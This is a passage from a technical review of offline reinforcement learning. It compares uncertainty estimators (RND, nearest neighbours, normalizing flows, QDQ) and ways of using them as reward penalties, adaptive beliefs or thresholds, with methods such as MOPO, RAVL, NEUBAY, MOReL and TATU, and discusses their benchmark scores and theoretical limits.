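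They instead used a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that encodes an action as a vector and reconstructs it from that vector and the state. The reconstruction error was mostly higher for the altered actions. This approach also depends on training details, because the vector had 12 numbers while a Walker2d action has only 6, so the architecture alone does not prevent accurate reconstruction of unfamiliar actions.

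Nikulin and colleagues repeated the RND test on the same dataset and found that, unlike in the earlier study, the error clearly separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones, about as well as a trained ensemble of 25 critics. The only difference they found in the earlier study's public code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the target. A predictor that is too small may fail to match the target even on the recorded pairs, so its error is high everywhere. But the earlier paper does not list its RND settings, so the cause is unproven. Nikulin and colleagues also found that a predictor larger than the target sometimes matched it on unfamiliar pairs, which makes the error too low.

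Even with a working detector, an offline agent that used RND as a penalty scored below both CQL and SAC-N. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that the policy could not find low-error actions by following gradients. To test this, they removed the critic and trained the policy to minimize the RND error, while keeping SAC's bonus for randomness. Since recorded actions have the lowest error, the policy should have learned to imitate them. With most RND designs, the error stayed high, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones.

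The result depended on how the target network combined the state with the action. The simplest method, *concatenation*, joins them into one list, so in the first layer the state only adds an amount to each unit's input. *Feature-wise linear modulation* (FiLM) also lets the state rescale the features h computed from the action:

output = γ(s) · h + β(s)

FiLM's γ and β are normally learned functions, but in the target network they stay random and fixed. With FiLM, the policy reduced the error and imitated the recorded actions. In a small problem with four states and two-dimensional actions, FiLM gave smooth gradients that pointed to the minimum from everywhere, while concatenation gave noisy gradients that pointed to it only from nearby.

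With a FiLM target, average scores on six Hopper and Walker2d datasets also depended on how the predictor combined state and action, ranging from 67.3 to 99.9. The best predictor used a bilinear layer, which multiplies state and action features together. Other combinations worked in further tests, and Nikulin and colleagues caution that different designs may suit other problems.

Their final algorithm, SAC-RND, averaged 85.2 on 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, the same as EDAC. They describe it as only slightly behind RORL, an ensemble method that averaged 85.7, but RORL's average covers only 15 of the datasets, on which SAC-RND averaged 82.3. On the antmaze tasks, SAC-RND averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for MSG, and its scores varied widely between training runs on some mazes.

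The replication is good evidence that RND can detect random and noisy actions. It did not include the hardest case from the earlier test, in which each action is ordinary but belongs to a different state. Only a network that combines state and action well can detect that mismatch. A designer can run both the mismatch test and the test without a critic using only the recorded data.

### Nearest neighbours and density models

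The distance estimator in *DARL* finds the k-th nearest recorded pair. If that pair is at distance R in l dimensions, then k of the m recorded pairs lie within a ball of radius R, and the density there is approximately

density ≈ k / (m · volume of the ball)

The volume is proportional to Rˡ, so the negative logarithm of the density is l · log R plus a constant. Zhang, Shao and colleagues use l · log R as the uncertainty, so increasing the distance R from 0.1 to 1 adds as much uncertainty as increasing it from 1 to 10.

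Searching a million pairs in many dimensions is slow, so DARL first passes each pair through a fixed random network with fewer than ten outputs. It limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances, so that distances between outputs reflect distances between inputs. DARL then stores the outputs in a search tree, which takes less than a minute to build and never needs rebuilding because the network is fixed. Training ran at 28.8 epochs per second, compared with 31.5 for CQL.

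This guarantee fails when the output has fewer dimensions than the input. A HalfCheetah state-action pair has 23 dimensions, and any continuous function that maps all of that space into ten dimensions must give some different points the same output. An unfamiliar action can therefore get the same output as a recorded one. The recorded pairs may occupy far fewer than 23 dimensions, but pairs with unfamiliar actions may lie outside those dimensions.

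Zhang, Shao and colleagues compared the estimators in a simple world where the state is a position and the action is a movement. The dataset mixed two policies, one moving about 1 unit right and the other about 1 unit left. Dropout gave similar uncertainty to most state-action pairs. A model ensemble detected unfamiliar states but gave poor estimates for unfamiliar actions. A variational autoencoder detected unfamiliar actions beyond 1.1 in either direction, but not those in the gap between the two policies. Only the nearest-neighbour measure was low near the data and high elsewhere. In the test with noisy Hopper actions, the ensemble failed to detect small amounts of noise, while DARL's measure detected noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

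They conclude that dropout and ensembles are untrustworthy in offline learning, but in their tests they define "unfamiliar" by distance, which is what their own estimator measures. If an ensemble has learned that position changes by the size of the movement, its members' predictions of the next position after a movement of 0.5 should agree. Predicting the reward is harder, because it jumps from −1 for moving left to +1 for moving right. They would have had to measure prediction errors to show that low disagreement there was a mistake.

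They also claim in their theorem that, in linear environments, the nearest-neighbour measure estimates the linear bonus for a suitable β. But in the two-feature example, the points at distances 1.4 and 9 had the same bonus, so no single β can make the distance measure match it at both.

A *normalizing flow* estimates density without a search. It is an invertible network g that turns the recorded pairs into points with a known distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x is then

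p(x) = Gaussian density at g(x) · | det(dg/dx) |

The second factor corrects for how much g stretches or compresses space around x. For example, g(x) = (x − 3)/2 maps x = 5 to 1, where the Gaussian density is 0.242. The second factor is 0.5, so p(5) = 0.242 × 0.5 = 0.121. A flow needs one trained network and one pass per estimate. Later sections use density to define a region in which a controller can stay.

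A point can have high density even when no data lie near it. In a standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions, samples lie about 10 units from the centre, but the density at the centre is about e⁵⁰ times the density at a typical sample. A density threshold would therefore treat the centre as the most familiar point.

### Sampling from a distribution of returns

*Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents QDQ, which estimates the uncertainty of a state-action pair by sampling several returns from a generative model and computing their variance. To train the model, QDQ slides a fixed-length window along every recorded trajectory and adds up the discounted rewards inside it. The model learns the distribution of these sums for each state and action.

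The generative model is a *consistency model*, distilled from a diffusion model so that it can produce a sample in one step. Training involves two generative models, but sampling afterwards is fast. Zhang, Fang and colleagues argue that the many steps of ordinary diffusion would add fluctuations to the variance. They use returns from the behaviour policy because these come from real data, and they assume that the behaviour policy and the learned policy have similar sets of highly uncertain actions.

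The main weakness is that the variance of returns includes aleatoric uncertainty, such as the randomness of the behaviour policy's later choices. For an action missing from the dataset, the model has to extrapolate, and nothing in its training ensures that the sampled returns will vary widely. The window also leaves out later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and constant rewards, a window of 100 steps would miss about 37% of the discounted return.

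QDQ's penalty can also raise the value estimates it is meant to lower. For actions whose standard deviation is above a threshold, it divides the estimated value by that standard deviation. A value of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 20, so the division is pessimistic only if the rewards are suitably scaled.

### Choosing an estimator

For an agent that only has to avoid unfamiliar actions, RND and nearest neighbours are suitable because they need little compute and environment noise does not affect their estimates. When the number of noisy samples matters, a Laplace approximation on a value network or dynamics model is more suitable, provided that the learned features separate unfamiliar state-action pairs from familiar ones. The table's entries for randomized priors and epinets apply when these methods predict values. None of the estimators is guaranteed to bound the error of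 a deep network.

| Estimator | Target measured | Networks needed | Grows with distance from the data? | Does environment noise contaminate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Value error in UWAC | One, with many passes | Not reliably; nearly flat in DARL's tests | Noisy or changing targets can affect it |
| Randomized priors | Value error | Several heads or networks, plus fixed priors | Often, by an amount that depends on β | Little, once samples are plentiful |
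| Epinet | Value error | One main and one small network | Often, if the features separate the pairs | Little, once samples are plentiful |
| Last-layer Laplace | Error of the network's output; choice of action in DUAL | One, with sampled last layers | In feature space, along poorly covered directions | Yes, if the total includes predicted noise or policy randomness |
| Random network distillation | Novelty | Two, one of them fixed | Often, depending on size and how state and action combine | No |
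| Nearest neighbours (DARL) | Distance from the data | One fixed network and a search tree | Yes in feature space, but logarithmically | No |
| Normalizing flow | Density of the data | One | Usually, but high density can occur away from samples | No |
| QDQ | Spread of the behaviour policy's returns | A diffusion model and a consistency model | No guarantee | Yes, directly |

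## Using the estimate as a penalty when training a policy

The simplest way to make an agent act on an uncertainty estimate is to subtract the estimate from the reward. The designer trains a dynamics model on the dataset, replaces each predicted reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

and then trains a policy in the simulated environment with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Here u is the uncertainty estimate, and λ, the *penalty weight*, sets how much reward the agent gives up per unit of uncertainty. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it also lowers the values of earlier actions that lead towards uncertain states.

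MOPO (2020) is the original algorithm of this kind. It trains the policy on short rollouts in the model, as MBPO does, but with penalized rewards. The penalty lets the policy cross a few uncertain steps if enough reward lies beyond them, whereas a hard cut-off would end the rollout at the first step that is too uncertain.

### From model error to a lower bound

The argument for the penalty starts from an exact identity. Let V(s) be the true value of state s under a policy π, and define

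G(s, a) = (average of V(s′) under the model) − (average of V(s′) in the true environment)

If the rewards are known, then

return in the model − true return = γ · (discounted sum of G along π's path in the model)

This follows from taking a path that runs entirely in the true environment and switching its steps to the model one at a time. Each switch changes the expected return by that step's discounted G, and these changes add up to the full difference in expected return between the model and the true environment. The agent can sample paths in the model freely, but it cannot compute G, because G depends on V, the value in the true environment.

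*MOPO* therefore bounds the size of G by c times a distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. It then assumes an *admissible* estimator u, one that is never smaller than this distance. With λ = γc, the penalized return of every policy is at most its true return, and the policy with the highest penalized return satisfies

true return ≥ max over π of [ true return of π − 2λ · (discounted sum of u along π's path in the model) ]

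This resembles Jin and colleagues' pessimism bound, except that the uncertainty adds up along a simulated path. If u is small along the behaviour policy's path, the learned policy should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy.

The constant c depends on the choice of distance. For total variation distance, with rewards of size at most 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99. In a deterministic environment, this distance is the same whether a prediction is wrong by a millimetre or a kilometre. Either error would incur a penalty of at least 99, so the bound is useless unless the model is exactly right. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, there is a better option. With L = 5 and a prediction error of 0.01, the penalty is only about 0.05. But *MOPO* says this condition is generally impossible to verify in the offline setting. The NeurIPS meta-review of *MOPO*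 also mentions the loose bound as a limitation.

The implementation replaces the admissible estimator with a heuristic, setting u to the largest noise level that any ensemble member predicts. This measures aleatoric uncertainty by design. If every member confidently predicts the wrong next state, u is small, the assumption fails, and the penalized return can exceed the true one. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes such ensemble heuristics as setting an upper bound on the model's true error. However, *MOPO* itself states that the estimator has no theoretical guarantee but was accurate enough to perform well.

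On 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, the penalty raised the average score from 23.5 with plain MBPO to 36.7, and improved the score on 11 of them. On the other, a Hopper dataset that included expert data, the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7, although the unpenalized scores there varied widely between runs.

Two further tasks required the agent to go beyond the recorded behaviour. In the first, the data showed HalfCheetah running, and the new rewards were for jumping as well. MOPO achieved an average return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded trajectory and 1,070 for the best method that stayed close to the behaviour policy. In the second, a four-legged robot recorded running straight ahead had to run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO scored 2,531 and unpenalized MBPO only 14, but a method that stayed close to the behaviour policy scored 2,333, so going beyond the data helped much less than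 in the first task.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 1.0 and a predicted reward of 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.4. The penalized reward of the uncertain option is 1.5 − 0.4λ. At λ = 1 it is 1.1, so the agent picks the uncertain option, and at λ = 2 it is 0.7, so the agent picks the certain one. The preference flips at λ = 1.25, where 1.5 − 0.4λ = 1.0.

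Whether the agent should switch depends on the true reward of the uncertain option. If that reward is 0.9, any λ above 1.25 leads to the right choice, but the penalized reward is a lower bound on it only when λ is at least 1.5. If the true reward is 1.4, every λ above 1.25 leads to the wrong choice. The dataset may contain nothing that distinguishes these cases.

The best weight also depends on the scales of the disagreement measure and the rewards. Doubling the disagreement measure everywhere moves the point where the preference flips from 1.25 to 0.625, while multiplying all rewards by ten instead moves it to 12.5. If episodes can end early, too large a weight also gives the policy an incentive to end them. With a reward of 1 per step, an uncertainty of 0.9 and λ = 1.25, each step is worth −0.125 after the penalty, so a simulated robot would do better by falling over and ending the episode.

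*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) calls λ = γc the degree of pessimism, but that formula applies only to an admissible estimator. *MOPO* lets the user choose λ and advises a larger value if the heuristic underestimates the true error and a smaller one if the heuristic overestimates it. Following this advice requires knowing the error on the states and actions the trained policy will visit, but held-out transitions come from the behaviour policy and can't be used to measure the error outside the states and actions it visited.

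A designer cannot use the learned model to choose λ either. Since u is never negative, raising λ can only lower the best penalized return, so a designer who chose the λ with the highest penalized return in simulation would always choose zero. Ranking the trained policies by their unpenalized simulated return would favor those that exploit the model's errors.

Benchmark studies usually avoid the problem by running candidate policies in the true environment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes this as common practice, including for the methods it compares against, and tunes its own algorithm the same way. Published scores therefore reflect well-chosen penalty weights, and a hospital or factory that cannot test policies should expect worse results.

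### What happens when the model is perfect

If penalties work by guarding against model error, a more accurate model should reduce the need for them without making the agent worse. Sims and colleagues tested this by giving the agents the true dynamics. This made the penalties zero, so all algorithms of this type reduced to the same unpenalized procedure. The table compares this procedure with MOBILE, a leading algorithm that penalizes disagreement between ensemble members about the Bellman backup, and with RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

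| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
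| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Scores collapsed almost completely on Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper datasets. HalfCheetah was much less affected, and two of its scores hardly changed.

The cause is that no update corrects the values of states that the agent can reach only at the last step of a rollout, which Sims and colleagues call *edge-of-reach* states. Designers keep rollouts short to limit the buildup of model errors, but with γ = 0.99 and five steps, about 95% of any error in the last state's value carries back to the first action.

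Sims and colleagues observed this in a small environment where an agent moves around a plane. Full episodes lasted 30 steps, but training rollouts lasted only 10. Performance improved for about 25 passes of training. The policy then began to move toward positions it had not tried, whose values were too high by chance, and after about 160 passes it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point on the edge, regardless of the rewards. The correction mentioned earlier prevented this collapse and changed the values of only 0.4% of the states in training.

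The correct values are not available in practice, so RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) instead trains an ensemble of Q-functions on the rollouts and, like SAC-N, uses the lowest prediction in every target. The Q-functions tend to disagree at edge-of-reach states, because no training target fixes their values there, so the minimum is low. RAVL also includes EDAC's term for keeping the Q-functions' slopes different. EDAC applies the same minimum to recorded transitions, where it penalizes any action that differs much from the behaviour policy's. In RAVL, the current policy chooses the actions in the rollouts, so the penalty falls mainly on edge-of-reach states. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the recorded behaviour, which may explain why RAVL scored 78.7 on HalfCheetah medium and EDAC scored 65.9.

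With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 over 12 datasets and MOBILE averaged 80.0. RAVL's advantage is that it still works when the model improves, though it needs tuning. Sims and colleagues retuned the weight on the slope term for the true dynamics, raising it from 10 to 100 on the Walker2d medium dataset. RAVL also uses a shared minimum, a kind of target that Ghasemipour and colleagues found can mistakenly raise value estimates.

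### Why a good score does not validate the estimate

In this procedure, a more accurate estimate of model error can produce a much lower score. The true dynamics have no model error, so a penalty of zero is a perfect estimate. Agents trained with the true dynamics and zero penalty scored below 8 on all three Walker2d datasets, while agents trained with a learned model and imperfect estimates of its error scored between 87 and 116.

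A poor estimate of model error can also work well as a penalty if it happens to be high at edge-of-reach states. This is likely, since model error and edge-of-reach states both tend to occur far from the data. Sims and colleagues found that MOPO's penalty was positively correlated with the variance of RAVL's Q-ensemble, with coefficients of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. They conclude that existing penalties have mostly been solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident. The correlations alone are too weak to establish that, but the collapse under true dynamics is hard to explain otherwise.

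On the standard benchmarks, the learned model also has little error for a penalty to catch. On three datasets, the average reward per step in the learned model was 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96, against true values of 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96. Sims and colleagues accept that other environments may have both problems. On tasks with camera images, they kept a disagreement penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

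A designer who wants to know whether the uncertainty estimate u tracks model error has to compare u with measured errors, because the return of a policy trained with u as a penalty does not measure this.

### Adapting to uncertainty instead of avoiding it

A penalty discourages the agent from taking actions where the estimated uncertainty is high. But a deployed agent can observe the results of its actions and use them to choose later ones, even if nobody updates its network. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) argues that pessimism is therefore the wrong objective in many problems.

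One of their examples is a driver who learned a city from recordings made mostly on main roads. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. A side street takes 20 minutes if it is clear, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is blocked, the driver finds out after 3 minutes, turns back and arrives after 36 minutes in total. A pessimistic agent takes the main road every time. An agent that tries the side street and turns back when necessary averages 28 minutes, and takes only 6 minutes longer than the main road when the street is blocked.

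In their other example, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked, and an image shows which one. The agent has seen few such images and may misread a new one. If it chooses its action from the current state alone and the first door it tries is locked, it tries the same door for the rest of the episode, because the state hasn't changed. A larger penalty might change which door it tries first, but wouldn't make it try a different one after that.

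Suppose the agent gives the doors probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If it always tries the most likely door, it never gets out in 40% of episodes. If it remembers its failures and tries the doors from most to least likely, it needs 1.7 attempts on average. Without memory, the best random policy needs about 3.4 attempts on average, but it eventually gets out. This is one reason randomized policies can help in offline learning.

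Ghosh and colleagues formalize the problem by placing a probability distribution over all environments consistent with the dataset. At the start of each episode, the agent enters one of them without knowing which. They call this an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable problem in which the environment's identity is hidden. The objective is the average return over the distribution, instead of the return in a bad case. They prove that the best policy for this objective generally has to adapt during the episode, and that in some problems every policy without memory does far worse.

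The policy does not need the whole history. The current state is enough if the policy also receives the *relative belief*, which records how much more or less plausible each environment has become since the episode began:

b(environment) = probability given the data and the episode so far ÷ probability given the data alone

In the door example, all four weights start at 1. After the first door turns out to be locked, its weight falls to 0 and the others rise to 1/0.4 = 2.5. An *uncertainty-adaptive* policy takes b as an extra input, so it changes its behaviour only when the evidence changes.

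A reliable distribution over dynamics is hard to learn, so Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, uses an ensemble of value functions instead. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* points out that APE-V trains these functions with SAC-N's minimum, which reintroduces pessimism. On the 11 D4RL locomotion datasets for which that paper lists a score for APE-V, APE-V averaged 72.7 and EDAC, which does not adapt, averaged 73.6. The theory shows that adaptation can matter greatly, but these scores give little sign that it does on these benchmarks.

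The case for adaptation also depends on the policy being able to recover from its mistakes and use what it learned, as a driver can after turning onto a blocked street but a robot can't after stepping off a ledge. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper from September 2026, limits its argument to policies that will continue to improve through interaction. It argues that giving almost no probability to actions missing from the dataset has a drawback for these policies, because later training may never rediscover the good ones. It adds that an adaptive policy can still be risk-averse.

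### NEUBAY

NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian"), from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, is the most thorough attempt to train such an agent without a penalty. It treats an ensemble of 100 dynamics models as the distribution over possible environments. Each rollout uses a single model drawn from the ensemble, and the agent is a recurrent network that can remember the whole episode. The agent therefore trains in many versions of the environment and has to infer which one it is in.

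A two-armed bandit shows the intended behaviour. Every recorded action pulls arm 0, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for arm 1 as for arm 0. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls arm 0 and earns about 50 over 100 pulls. An adaptive agent that tries arm 1 ten times and then keeps the better arm would earn about 90 if arm 1 gives a reward of 1 90% of the time, and about 46 if it does so 10% of the time. The penalty therefore avoids a loss of about 4 in the second case but gives up a gain of about 40 in the first.

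Removing the penalty brings back overestimated values, and NEUBAY controls them with long rollouts. After H simulated steps, the target for the first action is

(discounted sum of H predicted rewards) + γᴴ · Q(last state, next action)

With γ = 0.99, the Q-value at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 when H = 5 but 0.05 when H = 300. In a long rollout, an overestimate at the end therefore has little effect on the first action, provided that the predicted rewards are accurate. NEUBAY normalizes the features inside each model so that errors grow more slowly, and ends a rollout when the ensemble disagreement exceeds its highest value in the dataset. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least N steps, where N ranged from 64 to 512 across tasks.

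The table shows average scores for the full algorithm and for versions with one change each. NeoRL is a benchmark with the same three simulated robots but narrower data.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| With a small penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| With a large penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| With 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| With rollouts cut at the 90th percentile of disagreement | 22.5 | 16.7 |
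| Without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| Best conservative method compared (VIPO) | 83.6 | 73.3 |

NEUBAY set the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets across all benchmarks, but only three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets where the recorded behaviour was poor or moderately varied, but on only 3 of the 15 where competent behaviour covered a narrow range. On Hopper medium it scored 54.2, against 110.8 for the best conservative method. Adding a penalty there raised NEUBAY's score to 105.8, though the best penalty weight λ differed between datasets. On mazes with sparse rewards, it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best conservative method that uses a model.

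The agent in the row without memory could not adapt, yet it did slightly better on NeoRL than the agent with memory and lost only about four points on D4RL. On these locomotion tasks, NEUBAY's success seems to come mostly from long rollouts and little from adaptation. Memory mattered far more in the mazes, where removing it cut the average on the four tasks with nonzero scores from 43.2 to 1.3.

An agent trained without the penalty still needs a good ensemble. At least one member must be close to the true environment, or the agent never practises the adaptation it will need. The members' disagreement must also rise where long rollouts become unreliable. On HalfCheetah medium-expert data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the accumulated prediction error, but this was measured on the same dataset used to train the models. If all 100 models share an error, as the five members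 did with the pushed block, the rollout continues, no penalty lowers the reward, and the agent learns to rely on the wrong prediction. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* suggests bringing the penalty back where safety is critical.

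## Setting a threshold and interpreting the level sets

Unlike a penalty, a threshold does not let the agent accept more uncertainty in return for more reward. The agent may use a state-action pair only if its estimated uncertainty is at most some number c. The pairs that qualify form the *sublevel set* of the estimate u at c:

L(c) = { (s, a) : u(s, a) ≤ c }

The pairs where u(s, a) equals c form the *level set*, which is normally the boundary of this region. By definition, L(c) contains the pairs to which one particular estimator assigns a low value. Designers usually want to make stronger claims about L(c), but each of these requires an assumption beyond the definition.

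### Three readings of a sublevel set

| Reading | Extra assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| "There is enough data here" | The estimate is low only where the recorded pairs are plentiful | All ensemble members extend the same straight line far beyond the data |
| "The model's error is below a bound" | At every pair in the set, the error is at most a known multiple of the estimate | All five members predict that a block will move 1.00 metres, and it moves 1.50 |
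| "It is safe to act here" | The error is small, the predicted outcome is acceptable, and the agent can continue safely from the next state | The logs contain hundreds of collisions with a shelf, so the model predicts the next collision accurately |

The error at a pair can be large even with enough data nearby, as with the ball that hits a post, or small without enough data, as with the model that predicts well at unrecorded speeds. How much data is enough depends on the purpose, since estimating a discounted return takes far more samples than estimating an average reward.

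"Safe to act" is the most demanding interpretation because an outcome can be bad even when uncertainty about it is low. Safety also depends on later states, since an action inside the set may lead to a state where every available action is outside it.

### What a change of scale preserves

Applying a strictly increasing function g, such as a logarithm or multiplication by ten, to the estimate u leaves its family of sublevel sets unchanged. Only the threshold for each set changes, because u(s, a) ≤ c exactly when g(u(s, a)) ≤ g(c). For example, if three state-action pairs have estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.25 admits the first two. Squaring the estimates gives 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, and the squared threshold of 0.0625 admits the same two.

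The ranking of the pairs therefore determines the whole family of level sets. The sets are nested, because raising the threshold can only add pairs. A designer who sets the threshold at a percentile of the estimates on held-out data gets the same region from u, u² or log u. With a penalty, however, replacing u with u² in r − λu changes how the agent trades reward against uncertainty, and no choice of λ undoes the change everywhere.

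A level can serve as an error bound only if the estimate has the correct scale as well as the correct ranking. The earlier estimate that equalled one tenth of the true error everywhere has the same family of sublevel sets as the true error, but its 0.05 sublevel set contains errors of up to 0.5.

### MOReL's known and unknown regions

MOReL, an algorithm that Kidambi and co-authors introduced in 2020, uses a threshold ε to divide state-action pairs into two regions. In its theory, a pair is *known* if the learned model's distribution over next states is within a total variation distance of ε from the true one, and *unknown* otherwise. The agent trains in a modified copy of the model. Transitions in the known region follow the model, but any action in the unknown region sends the agent to a *halt state*, which it can never leave and which gives a very low reward. The policy therefore learns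 to avoid the unknown region unless every alternative is worse.

The guarantee is simplest when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the halt state pays 0. Let T be the step at which the best policy, running in the real environment, first enters the unknown region. If the agent finds the best policy for the modified model, then

shortfall ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)² + average of γᵀ / (1 − γ)

The first term covers model error inside the known region. The second covers the reward that the best policy would have collected after entering the unknown region, which the agent gives up. If the best policy never enters it, γᵀ counts as zero.

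Suppose γ = 0.99 and the best policy enters the unknown region in 5% of episodes. If it enters at the start, the second term is 5, out of a possible return of 100. If it enters at step 100, the term is only about 1.8. An ε of only 0.001 makes the model-error term much larger, at 19.8.

Lowering the threshold reduces ε but enlarges the unknown region, so the best policy is likely to enter it sooner and more often. The designer cannot compute either side of this trade-off from the dataset, because ε depends on the true dynamics and T depends on the best policy.

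In practice, MOReL replaces the distance to the true dynamics with ensemble disagreement. *Uncertainty-Driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes this measure as the largest distance between any two members' predicted means. The guarantee concerns the set where the model is accurate, but the algorithm uses the set where the members agree. The push on which all five members wrongly agreed would therefore count as known at any threshold.

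### Cutting rollouts short

Thresholds can also end a simulated rollout without sending the agent to a low-reward state. Frauenknecht and colleagues use one this way in MACURA, an algorithm for agents that collect their own data. Its practical rule differs from the theoretical ideal, which would continue a rollout only through states where the model's total variation distance from the true dynamics is at most κ for the policy's action. If κ is 0.01 and rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, their bound on the difference between simulated and real return over ten steps is about 2 × 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1.1.

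Since nobody can compute that set, MACURA instead uses the states where ensemble disagreement is below κ. Frauenknecht and colleagues justify the substitution by assuming that each network is flexible enough to represent the true dynamics, so that agreement indicates accuracy. Shared errors undermine this inference, because the networks can then agree and still be wrong.

The substitution also changes the scale. When two members predict the same noise and their means are one standard deviation apart, MACURA's disagreement measure is 0.125, while the total variation distance between their predictions is about 0.38. Setting κ to 0.01 for disagreement therefore does not guarantee the return bound. The set also depends on the policy, because a state belongs to it only if disagreement is low for the action the policy would take there. States can enter or leave the set as the policy changes, even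 if the model stays the same.

#### Adding uncertainty along the path

TATU, the method that Zhang, Lyu and colleagues propose, adds up the uncertainty of successive steps and ends the rollout when the total exceeds a threshold:

threshold = (largest u at any recorded pair) / α

Suppose the largest uncertainty in the dataset is 0.7 and α is 2, so the threshold is 0.35. If every simulated step has an uncertainty of 0.1, TATU keeps three steps and cuts the fourth, because the accumulated uncertainty then exceeds the threshold. Checking each step separately against 0.35 would never end this rollout. With α above 1, some of the recorded data also exceeds the threshold, so the pair with an uncertainty of 0.7 would be cut on the first step.

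When the estimates are added, their scale affects even the ranking of rollouts. A rollout with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.3 has a larger total than one with 0.5 and 0.05. If the designer squares the estimates first, the totals are 0.18 and about 0.25, and the order reverses. An increasing transformation leaves the level sets for single pairs unchanged, but it can change which whole rollouts pass.

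TATU's theory measures uncertainty by the learned model's distance from the true dynamics, but its implementation uses MOPO's noise-based estimate, so it may cut rollouts short in situations that are noisy but well covered by the dataset. The theory also gives little help in choosing the threshold, because its bound on the policy's shortfall includes a term at least as large as the greatest return any policy could earn, however large the dataset.

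The experiments are more encouraging. Over 12 D4RL datasets, adding TATU raised the average score of MOPO from 49.4 to 71.3 and of COMBO, another model-based algorithm, from 66.8 to 72.0. But MOPO's score on HalfCheetah medium fell from 73.1 to 61.9.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also varied α on a Hopper dataset collected while a policy was learning. The TD3+BC algorithm rewards a policy for staying close to recorded actions.

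| α (higher is stricter) | TATU with MOPO | TATU with TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.4 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 104.4 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 98.7 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 96.4 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 58.6 |

The best threshold for MOPO was among the worst for TD3+BC on the same recorded data. The two algorithms generated their rollouts with different policies, and they differ in how much bad or scarce simulated data hurts them. A threshold that maximizes return is therefore specific to the algorithm, and is weak evidence of where the model's error exceeds any particular size.

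#### Thresholds on energy

Fang and colleagues replace the ordinary dynamics model with an *energy-based* one, a network that assigns a number, the energy, to every combination of state, action and next state. Plausible next states should have low energy. The rollout ends if the lowest energy found for the next state is above a threshold δ. Within the low-energy region, their algorithm also penalizes disagreement about the value of the next state.

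The sublevel set then also marks the region where *another* uncertainty estimate can be relied on. Their theorem assumes that the disagreement penalty bounds the error only inside this low-energy region, which is weaker than assuming it for every state-action pair. The bound also includes a term for the chance that the best policy ever reaches a pair outside the region, much as MOReL's does. But their version ends the rollout at that point with a value of zero, which is pessimistic only if future rewards cannot be negative. If every remaining step has a reward of −1, the agent gets a higher return by ending the rollout than by continuing.

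Training also does not make energies comparable between state-action pairs. The loss compares the recorded next state with artificial ones *for the same state and action*, so adding a constant to all the energies of one pair leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose the recorded next state has an energy of −4 and an artificial one has 2. Energies of 6 and 12 would give the same loss, but a threshold of 0 accepts the pair in the first case and rejects it in the second. The threshold therefore relies on the network's tendency to vary smoothly.

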